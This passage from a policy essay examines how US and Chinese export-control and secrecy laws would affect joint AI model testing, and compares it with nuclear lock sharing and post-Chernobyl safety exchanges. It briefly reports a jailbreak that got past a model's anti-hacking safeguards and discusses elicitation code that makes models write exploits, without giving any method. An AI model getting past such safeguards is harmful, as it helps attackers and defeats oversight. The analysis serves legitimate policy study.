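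If an agency started a joint test in December, a dispute over minerals could mean that one of its Chinese partners needed a licence by January. The agency could reduce that risk by asking partners for their ownership records at the start. But a rule based on ownership may be hard to apply to state-backed institutes, which often have no shares.

### Model weights and access to models

The United States has had a specific control on model weights but never really enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the criteria.

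Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the Trump administration told its officials later in 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But the rule remained law for more than a year, and the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking whether it applied to their model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded it and removed the control on weights.

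Unpublished weights now probably fall into EAR99, unless some other control applies. If so, an American company could legally send its best closed model to an unlisted Chinese company for civilian use. Few companies would want to, and Commerce could still stop them with an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to notify a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a particular item.

Commerce used such a letter on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including through a deemed export (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic believed the government had acted because of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic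 could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on both models a few days later. While the first letter was in force, British and Chinese evaluators both needed a licence, so a similar letter could stop an international agency's test overnight.

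The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Commerce relied partly on its power to restrict exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China. Mayer Brown considers that concern plausible, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for using the power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm also notes that Commerce did not identify any item that the models were necessary for developing, producing or using, though the definition of technology seems to require one. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

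It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. BIS said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. On that view, black-box testing needs no licence, but the June letter treated the same kind of access as a controlled release. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't have the power the letter claimed.

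BIS has already changed its position on access to chips. It used to advise that the EAR did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the centre gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). An Nvidia H100 provides about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Google's private test with MLCommons used one H100, so the limit would hardly affect an ordinary joint test, but it could affect research that trains large models.

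### A Chinese evaluator's work, step by step

Suppose an agency employs a Chinese citizen who is in Washington on a work visa. She helps test a closed American model, moves to the agency's Singapore office to continue the work, and then sends material to colleagues in China. No is-informed letter applies to the model. The table gives the most likely answers under current rules.

| What she receives or sends | Licence if the recipient is unlisted, like her | Licence if the recipient is on the Entity List |
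|---|---|---|
| Access to the model through prompts | No, on BIS's older view | No, on the same view |
| Source code or training methods | Only if the item needs one for China | Yes |
| Model weights | Probably not | Yes |
| A report of scores | No | No |
| A private test set | Only if it contains controlled technology | Probably yes |
| Elicitation code | Yes, if it produces certain hacking tools | Yes |

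The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* advises that a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, although seeing its technology or source code may require one. By that logic, a Chinese member of the joint agency could probably send prompts to a model in Washington without a licence, but might need one to discuss how the developer's engineers built it.

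Export-control law is harder to apply to the model's answers. If the model explained an unpublished method for producing a dangerous pathogen, reading the answer might amount to receiving controlled technology. The testers can't know beforehand whether the model can produce such an answer, because that is what they are testing. It is also unclear whether the exporter would be the developer, the agency or the colleague who wrote the prompt. An agency could have an American run the most sensitive questions first, but that would make the test less joint.

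Moving to Singapore changes little. Taking files with her is an export to Singapore. If an American colleague there shows her source code, that is a deemed reexport to China, meaning a release abroad to a citizen of another country. Some regular employees are exempt, but an agency would have to check whether she qualified. If she didn't, she would need a licence for the same things as before.

She will also take what she knows to Singapore. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed applying personal knowledge from the United States abroad as a way of releasing technology. The current definition lists only inspection and exchange. On a literal reading, she can use American know-how in her own work there, but she may need a licence to explain it to someone else. That distinction would be hard to enforce among colleagues who share an office.

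Her report would be the easiest thing to send to China if it contained only scores and a general description of the test. The test set might need a licence if it included unpublished answers about making weapons. Most other questions would probably be EAR99, and she could send them to an unlisted institute.

The elicitation code carries the greatest legal risk. Since 2022, the EAR have controlled software made to generate, command or deliver "intrusion software", and technology for developing it. A program that made a model write and run exploits could fall under these controls, while one that only repeated prompts and counted correct answers probably would not. The technology controls exempt exchanges of information needed to fix a vulnerability or respond to an incident. This exemption would help governments tell each other how an agent broke in, but it doesn't fit an elicitation kit for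 a planned test well.

Building a new test in Singapore would not necessarily remove American control. Foreign software or technology going to China can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. If a test were worth $100,000 and $30,000 came from controlled American code, the rules would still apply. A test that nobody sells is hard to price, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it was over the limit.

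If the Chinese recipient worked for a military-intelligence body, the agency would need a licence to share even an EAR99 test set. US law also bars Americans from supporting the spread of weapons of mass destruction, even if they export nothing.

### China's limits on its own experts

The evaluator would also have to follow Chinese law. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers both transfers out of the country and the supply of controlled items by Chinese citizens to foreign organisations and individuals. If she brought a controlled Chinese method to Singapore, she might need Beijing's permission to show it to her colleagues. Chinese law can treat what she tells them as an export, just as American law can treat what they tell her as one. Beijing's draft controls on AI technologies would make her more likely to need permission, depending on the final wording.

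China's secrecy rules are broader and harder for outsiders to predict. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not officially a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. People with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and some restrictions continue after they leave their jobs. A researcher from a state-backed laboratory might therefore be unable to describe an accident even if the laboratory wanted to disclose it.

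Test records could also fall under data law. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security assessment before certain companies and institutions send "important data" abroad. China relaxed the procedure in 2024, and these organizations now have to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so. This probably makes ordinary test scores easier to send. Logs that contain users' conversations would also raise privacy questions.

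China's revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" without defining them precisely. A cautious Chinese expert would probably share only what a superior had approved in writing. Americans might then take that caution as evidence that Beijing was not keeping its side of the agreement.

### An exemption for safety work

The EAR contain an exception that lets exporters send equipment and software to the IAEA for its nuclear inspections without applying for a licence each time. Washington could write a similar exception for an AI agency, naming the offices and staff who may receive material and the kinds of test they may run.

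Such an exception would save time, since the government may take up to 90 days to decide on a licence application. A joint test of a model before release might be pointless by then. The exception would also reassure employees, who may otherwise avoid a useful conversation because they can't tell whether it would be a crime.

An export-control exception for AI as broad as the IAEA's could let China legally obtain some of the most valuable material in a test. The best elicitation code could help an evaluator's home laboratory improve its models, whereas an inspector doesn't learn to build a better reactor from equipment that measures uranium.

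A wider exception for all "safety research" would be even harder to defend, because companies could label ordinary product research as safety work. If officials discovered the mislabelling after a method had reached China, they could not get it back. A licence requirement at least means that someone considers the recipient and the details before anything is sent.

The June letter to Anthropic suggests a narrower approach, in which Commerce exempts named partners and their foreign employees for a particular model. This would let the department approve one joint test without opening a permanent channel. But an exemption by letter is easy to withdraw, so Chinese testers would have little reason to rely on it.

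Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead use a category for temporary controls to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know, before agreeing to a test, which models needed a licence. But a precise threshold could show foreign governments which abilities Washington considers most dangerous.

For much of the useful work, however, it would be enough to explain the existing rules clearly. BIS could publish an opinion confirming that scores, sanitised incident reports and ordinary black-box tests don't need a licence, and give examples of elicitation code that does. This would settle most of the easy cases and leave officials to review the difficult ones. Beijing would need to give its own experts a similar assurance, or the American opinion would only make it easier for information to flow from the US to China.

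## Nuclear weapon safety devices shared with Moscow and withheld from Beijing

American officials have faced a similar decision before, over the permissive action link (PAL), a coded safety lock built into nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about the technology. Twenty years later, it refused to help China with it, even though the two countries were by then cooperating against the Soviet Union.

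In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power protect its weapons. He argued that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and whether the two countries' specialists had already worked together.

He argues that engineers can build a simple safety device from a description, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. That work brings foreigners close to the weapons, and a government is more likely to accept it if earlier contact has taught its specialists whom they can trust and what they can safely discuss.

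### How the locks changed

President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The early PALs were fairly crude combination locks or coded switches that engineers added to existing weapons to keep them from arming until someone entered the right code. A thief with tools and enough time might have removed or bypassed them.

Later PALs sit deep inside the warhead, among the parts that arm and fire it. Many also stop working after a few wrong codes. To get around one, a thief would have to take the warhead apart and would probably break something it needs in order to explode.

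The early kind is a coded switch in the arming circuit. A Soviet engineer told only this could design a lock for a Soviet weapon without learning anything about American ones. A useful explanation of the later kind would have to cover the path of the firing signal and which parts a thief can't bypass, which would reveal how the United States builds warheads.

Sharing the design of a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, would also help anyone who had stolen an American weapon. The design would show a thief where to cut to defeat the lock physically, even though knowing how a good lock works shouldn't reveal its code. American officials therefore had some reason to fear that helping others build PALs would show them how to get past American ones.

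### What Moscow learned

The Kennedy administration let the Soviets know about permissive action links (PALs) between 1961 and 1963. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. The idea also came up at a scientists' conference and in private talks. The Americans shared only the concept, so the Soviets had to do the engineering themselves.

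Sharing the idea was in Washington's interest. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted, and a lock would not make a Soviet warhead more powerful or more accurate. But it is hard to know how much the American hint influenced Soviet designs. The case is therefore better evidence that a government will share such an idea than that sharing it works.

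RAND credits this success partly to earlier engagement between American and Soviet experts. That doesn't fit Ding's account, in which the idea was simple enough to pass on without much contact. RAND's explanation fits the later exchange with Russia much better.

That exchange ran from 1994 to 2007 and dealt with more complex matters. Under a warhead safety and security agreement, U.S. and Russian weapons laboratories shared unclassified work on preventing accidents and theft. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates the start of Los Alamos's cooperation with Russian laboratories to 1992, when Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, made his first visit. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and Washington urgently wanted the Soviet weapons kept safe.

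### What Beijing asked for

Ding's second case is the American laboratories' exchange with China in the 1990s, when Chinese scientists asked for PALs and did not get them. According to Hecker, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, had received an earlier request in 1982, when he visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

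The legal argument for refusing China was weak. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, but it counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as a state that has them. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

After talking to Chinese scientists, Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The designs apparently lacked one-point safety, the assurance that an accidental detonation at a single point of the conventional explosive would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The warheads also didn't seem to use explosives that are harder to set off by accident.

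Hecker wanted to cooperate with China on warhead safety, general science, the protection of nuclear material and the conversion of defence work to civilian uses. The State Department approved an exchange in July 1994 but limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards, the measures that keep track of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

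The approved work went fairly well. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to protect and account for nuclear material. But Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons scientists because it couldn't follow up on the research they had discussed.

### Spying through the exchanges

Each side had reason to think that the other would use visits to gather intelligence. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur, and Los Alamos analysed them. American scientists wanted to know about the ground there because it affects how strongly a nuclear test shakes distant instruments. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked with foreign intelligence analysis. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists, but still gave the group extraordinary access.

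The Chinese hosts also kept secrets. They tested a nuclear device on 7 October 1994, the week Hecker's delegation was visiting their main weapons laboratory, and Hecker didn't know about it at the time.

What China learned is less clear, but Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were more interested in how Americans organise research than in the details of particular weapons. They later rebuilt their weapons laboratories on a similar scientific model and set up a graduate school, partly to preserve the tacit knowledge of the generation that had tested bombs.

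Hecker presents this as evidence against the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by theft. A realist could find it more worrying than theft, because it suggests that the most valuable knowledge a visitor gains may not be classified. But Hecker also credits Chinese scientists who had studied and worked in the United States, so the laboratory visits may have contributed only a little.

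### The Cox Report

A House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating Chinese access to American rocket technology in 1998 and widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories that October. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information on six other warheads.

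The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use elements of it in new missiles. Its report was still classified when the New York Times ran a front-page story in March 1999 about Chinese spying at Los Alamos. Two days later, the government announced the firing of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

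A more measured assessment by a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage and had probably sped up its weapons work as a result. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It noted that the laboratory contacts could be valuable for safety and asked for a separate assessment of them.

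There was a leak, but neither the informant's documents nor Lee's case showed that it came through the exchanges. Congress and American agencies still strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Hecker isn't a neutral witness, because he had run Los Alamos and promoted the exchanges, but his account of how they ended is detailed and includes his own side's failures.

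Attempts to restart the programme in the following decade stalled over the wording of an American letter. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted it to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree that it was legal, but not that both sides had benefited. Qian would not drop the condition. The Cox Report had humiliated the scientists who built China's bomb, because many Chinese people believed they had stolen it.

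China's weapons laboratories could still work with Russia when the United States refused to work with them. Russian specialists visited the main laboratory in May 1993 to calibrate sensors useful in weapons research, and Hecker found signs that the two countries' cooperation was continuing in 2020. He and his colleagues thought that China might have had Russian help with PALs by 1994, but had no proof. If they were right, the American refusal kept American designs secret but did not keep PALs from China, and Washington lost the chance to learn how the Chinese PALs worked.

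### Pakistan's offer of basic equipment

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration worried that terrorists might steal one and considered sharing PALs, but decided against it. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, according to the NZ Herald.

RAND reports that American policymakers also feared risk compensation. They thought better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall risk. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2007) put the arsenal at about 60 warheads and noted that Pakistan reportedly stored them unassembled, with the nuclear core away from the explosives, which makes a weapon hard to steal or fire by mistake.

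Pakistan got simpler help instead. Dawn lists helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and a training centre. The programme cost almost $100 million over six years, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), and may have been less effective because Pakistan was reluctant to reveal details of its arsenal. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* adds that American law limited what Washington could provide.

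The New York Times, which revealed the programme in 2007, reported that the Pakistanis suspected any American part in their warheads might hide a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. Proving that a complicated device contains no such switch would be very hard. The Soviets had no reason to worry about this in the 1960s, because they had received an idea and could build the lock themselves.

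### Does Ding's theory explain the cases?

The four cases fit Ding's theory, but they also fit other explanations.

| Case | Relations with Washington | Earlier contact between weapons specialists | Main technology at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Very hostile | Little | The idea of a coded lock | Shared |
| China, 1980s–1999 | Mixed | Visits, but little joint work | Modern locks and warhead safety | Withheld |
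| Pakistan, after 1998 | Partner after 2001 | Little | Modern locks | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Fairly good | Joint research from 1992 | Warhead safety | Shared |

US decisions about sharing nuclear safety devices don't fit a crude version of the relative-gains argument, in which states simply refuse to help their worst enemies. If that were correct, Washington would have kept the idea for the devices from Moscow and been more generous to Pakistan.

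Grieco's formula fits these cases better because it also includes the gap in gains. Hearing about a coded switch gave the Soviets almost no military advantage, so the gap was close to zero, and even a very suspicious government could share the idea. The gap would have been larger in detailed talks about warheads with China, which had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union. Hecker says that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, but that China "would clearly have more to learn".

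Complexity and relative gains are hard to separate because the more complex a lock is, the more its owner has to reveal to explain it, and the more a less experienced rival stands to gain. The best way to tell them apart is to look for technology that is complex but has little military use.

One such project began in 2009, when American and Chinese engineers agreed to convert small Chinese-built research reactors so that they no longer needed weapons-grade uranium. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, 2020) describes how the engineers had to redesign the fuel so that the reactors would perform as well as before. In Nigeria's reactor, they cut the fuel's share of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, from 90% to 13%. The United States paid $1.7 million and built a test facility in China, and China paid to convert the reactors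 it had supplied. The partners finished converting Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018.

This difficult technical work needed close contact, and it succeeded even though the Cox Report had ended cooperation on weapons a decade before the work began. Complexity alone was therefore not the obstacle. Ding could reply that the engineers had the contact his theory requires, since American laboratories had worked with the same Chinese civilian institute on safeguards since 1984. But the work's low military value probably mattered at least as much.

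The prior-contact explanation has a bigger problem. Chinese scientists first toured Los Alamos in 1978, and a group from the weapons programme, including the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited in 1988. The Americans had known the Russian laboratories for only about two years when the warhead safety exchange began. Ding could fairly answer that tours and lectures count for less than joint research. But contact with China stayed shallow largely because Washington restricted it. If officials did so because they distrusted China, the lack of contact was partly a result of the decision it is supposed to explain.

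Domestic politics explains the end of the Chinese exchange better than the complexity of the technology or the amount of contact between specialists. The technology had not changed between 1998 and 1999, and the specialists knew each other better than before. But politics can't explain everything, because officials had refused PALs to China long before the Cox Report.

The Russian case also shows that years of contact don't guarantee cooperation. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of a 2014 expert meeting, reports that a new agreement in 2013 left out Russia's defence ministry, and two decades of joint work on warhead security ended. Russian officials had never liked American visits to their sites.

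There are only four cases and at least four plausible explanations, so comparing the cases cannot show which factor decided the outcomes. Dividing the cases into successes and failures is also rough, since China received a good deal of help with nuclear materials but none with warheads. Ding's theory explains what it takes to transfer a safety technology more convincingly than it explains why governments agree to do it.

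### Simple and complex methods in AI

Some AI safety measures, such as two-person approval for running a powerful model or OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, are about as easy to describe as an early PAL. A Chinese laboratory could set up its own version of either from a description, so it wouldn't have to worry about a hidden switch.

A simple AI method isn't necessarily safe to share. The idea of a coded lock was harmless because it was easy to explain and did nothing for the weapon's power. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also takes only a few sentences to explain, but it made models much more useful. An agency would have to ask both how easy a method is to explain and whether it would make models more useful.

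Sharing other methods would probably require engineers from both sides to work together. For example, a detector that looks for signs of deception inside one model may need a lot of adjustment before it works on another, and its designers may know from experience which alarms to ignore. Engineers could write some of this down as code, which can include far more detail than a speech about locks. The recipient would then have to trust the code or check it, and would have the same worry about hidden switches that Pakistan had.

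One participant at the Stanley Foundation's meeting said that effective nuclear security was 80% culture and 20% equipment. The figures are a guess, but the point probably applies to AI laboratories too. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw a security alert and still let a test continue. Written procedures alone might not teach another laboratory when to take an alarm seriously.

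Specialists who will later need to discuss sensitive methods could start with work that threatens neither side. The reactor conversions suggest how, because the engineers solved a real problem in countries where neither government had weapons secrets to protect. For AI, the closest equivalent may be testing and repairing an open-weight model from a third country. American and Chinese testers could compare methods without access to each other's unreleased models, though each side would still learn something about how the other works.

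Such contact is easy to lose. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. Experts from both countries met there unofficially in July 2026, but by then strategic competition had "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that helped host the meeting.

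## Reactor safety exchange with the Soviet Union after Chernobyl

Western governments and companies found it much easier to exchange safety information with the Soviet Union about power stations than about weapons. The exchange about power stations grew quickly after a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. But it began with a Soviet report that left out one of the most likely causes of the accident.

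### Secrecy before and after the explosion

American and Soviet experts had shared some information on reactor safety during the Cold War. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that the exchange stopped when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Discussions restarted only after President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in 1985.

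Soviet organisations were also bad at warning each other. In 1975, an accident at Leningrad revealed weaknesses in the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), Chernobyl's staff did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why. In 1983, a plant in Lithuania discovered a dangerous flaw in the RBMK's shutdown system. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would correct it, but made no changes.

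The Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion for more than two days. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactivity from abroad, and that evening the Soviet government announced the accident in a few sentences. On 9 May, it told the visiting head of the IAEA that it was willing to provide information.

### What the Soviet delegation told Vienna

At an IAEA review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986, a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented the first published account of the accident.

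The delegates were open about one serious flaw in the RBMK. Its cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. If more water turns to steam, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power can rise and boil still more water. The delegates said the operators had accidentally put the reactor in a state where this could happen, mainly by breaking rules during a test.

They did not mention the flaw in the shutdown system. Operators stop an RBMK by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, but most of these rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so pressing the emergency button could at first speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to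 go all the way in.

The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) jointly with the Soviet experts. The report, known as INSAG-1, largely accepted the Soviet experts' account. The group's 1992 revision, INSAG-7, changed several conclusions.

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown rods | Too slow | Also badly designed; lowering them was probably decisive |
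| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | A violation | Authorised by the chief engineer, and probably irrelevant |
| Blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Removed a protection that would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
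| Too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but operators did not know how dangerous it was |

INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly, especially in changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed even the revised account, arguing in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 was also wrong about how the cooling water had behaved.

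Some Soviet leaders knew before the Vienna meeting that the operators were not the only problem. At a Politburo discussion on 3 July, Boris Shcherbina, who headed the official investigation, called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" in their design, according to a record in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. It isn't clear who decided what the delegation could say, or how much each delegate knew about the control rods.

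Outsiders found the missing cause partly by using Soviet data. The delegation had disclosed the rod positions and the power distribution in the core just before the accident. When Western analysts put these figures into their models, some had difficulty reproducing the power surge from boiling alone, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987.

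### What states have to report

On 26 September 1986, a month after the Vienna meeting, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one on early notification of a nuclear accident and the other on assistance. The notification convention came into force that October and now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

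The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets a fairly narrow duty to notify. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then send the information it has about the facility, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keep updating it. Each state must also keep a contact point open at all times.

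The state has to report the cause of the accident only as far as it is relevant to the release across the border. The Soviet Union could therefore have argued that it had no duty to explain the shutdown rods, since a neighbour can decide whether to keep children indoors if it knows where the cloud is going, even if it knows nothing about the rods. States can also provide information in confidence, which limits how others may use it.

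The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites and some uses of radioactive material. It does not list nuclear weapons. States may report other accidents voluntarily, and according to a declaration by Egypt on the IAEA's list of reservations, China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all said they were willing to do so. Reporting of a warhead accident therefore depends on a political promise, even though the convention would legally require a state to report a similar release from a power station.

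The assistance convention sets up a procedure for requesting experts and equipment. A state that receives a request must quickly say whether it can help, but doesn't have to help. Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn in the process, which makes it easier to let foreigners onto a damaged site.

### Exchange between governments and operators

These conventions deal with emergencies. The IAEA has also run an incident reporting system since 1983 to help countries learn from smaller failures. A national coordinator writes up events that may be useful to other countries, including their causes and the repairs. Participating governments can read the reports but normally do not publish them. This confidentiality encourages governments to be frank, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to judge how frank the Soviet reports were.

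The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a direct exchange. An American team toured Soviet plants in March 1987, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, but found its hosts reluctant to discuss formal cooperation. Reagan and Gorbachev called for an agreement that December, and the two governments signed one on 26 April 1988, exactly two years after the accident. The agreement created ten working groups.

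The group on severe accidents agreed to exchange computer codes and check them in experiments, according to *Joint severe accident studies under US-USSR JCCCNRS*. In June 1989, Soviet specialists gave the NRC a set of documents, and Salomon asked in *Additional Document to PDR for US/USSR Joint Coordinating Committee* (1989) that they be placed in the agency's public reading room. But a Soviet official acknowledged in a letter in the NRC's files that cooperation in some other areas had not developed effectively.

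Reactor operators created their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow on 15 May 1989. They modeled it on an American institute that utilities had founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Lord Marshall, who chaired Britain's electricity generating board, told the opening session it was sad that operators had needed accidents to persuade them (Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*).

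A WANO member that has a significant accident can send a first notice before it knows the cause, and a full analysis later. One of four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris or Tokyo, checks whether the report is clear and complete and then sends it to every member. WANO can also issue recommendations to all members. It did this within six days of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and had detailed answers from every other nuclear plant in two months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

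In WANO's peer reviews, staff from other plants visit a power station and report to its operator. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* says that all of WANO's programmes are strictly confidential and that this is essential for honest exchange. WANO's members know which plant they are reading about, unlike readers of aviation's anonymous reports, and the secrecy mainly keeps the information from the public.

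Soviet and Western operators exchanged a good deal in both directions. Within WANO's first two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had visited Western plants, and Westerners had visited every former Soviet plant. Later American–Russian projects were also fairly balanced, at least in time spent. Nuclear Engineering International reported 323 person-days by Russian scientists in the United States and 354 by Americans in Russia. The Americans got Russian reactor data, which they used to check their own computer codes.

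Funding was much less balanced. By 2000, other countries and international organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion to make Soviet-designed reactors safer, including $545 million from the United States, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000).

Until 2011, peer reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and left out its design. Such a review of Chernobyl might have improved how operators planned tests but missed the design flaw in the shutdown rods.

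### Objections based on relative gains

Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, recalled strong opposition to the exchange from American military representatives. One officer stood on a chair at a meeting and told the others that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives. The story doesn't show whether he feared that the Soviet Union would gain more than the United States.

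The evidence is clearer for equipment. A week after the explosion, Soviet contacts asked for help from William Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon University, whose robots were already cleaning up Three Mile Island. Anderson reports in *U.S. Slow To Ease Export Controls On High-Tech Items* that American export controls delayed approval for six months, by which time the clean-up was nearly over. No American technology was used in the clean-up.

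The Soviet Union bought West German robots instead of American ones. The manufacturer said the buyers were frustrated with how long American licences took, according to the CIA's *Soviet Purchase of West German Robots for Decontamination at Chernobyl* (1986), an intelligence report that the agency had not fully evaluated. But Anderson, in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup*, reports that the Soviet official in charge blamed bureaucracy and the lack of a cooperation agreement. It is also unclear how many workers the American robots would have spared, because radiation, damp and debris had stopped one Soviet machine after another.

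Computers raised the same problem, and Western governments barred sales of large ones because the main Soviet user of computers was the military (Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*). In August 1990, the US government licensed the sale of six mainframes, worth $32 million, for analysing the safety of Soviet reactors, nine months after the manufacturer applied. The manufacturer said they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*, 1990).

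Officials were stricter when the buyer built weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that Russia's atomic energy ministry first said it wanted supercomputers for environmental modelling, but its minister later suggested in a letter that they might be used for work on warheads.

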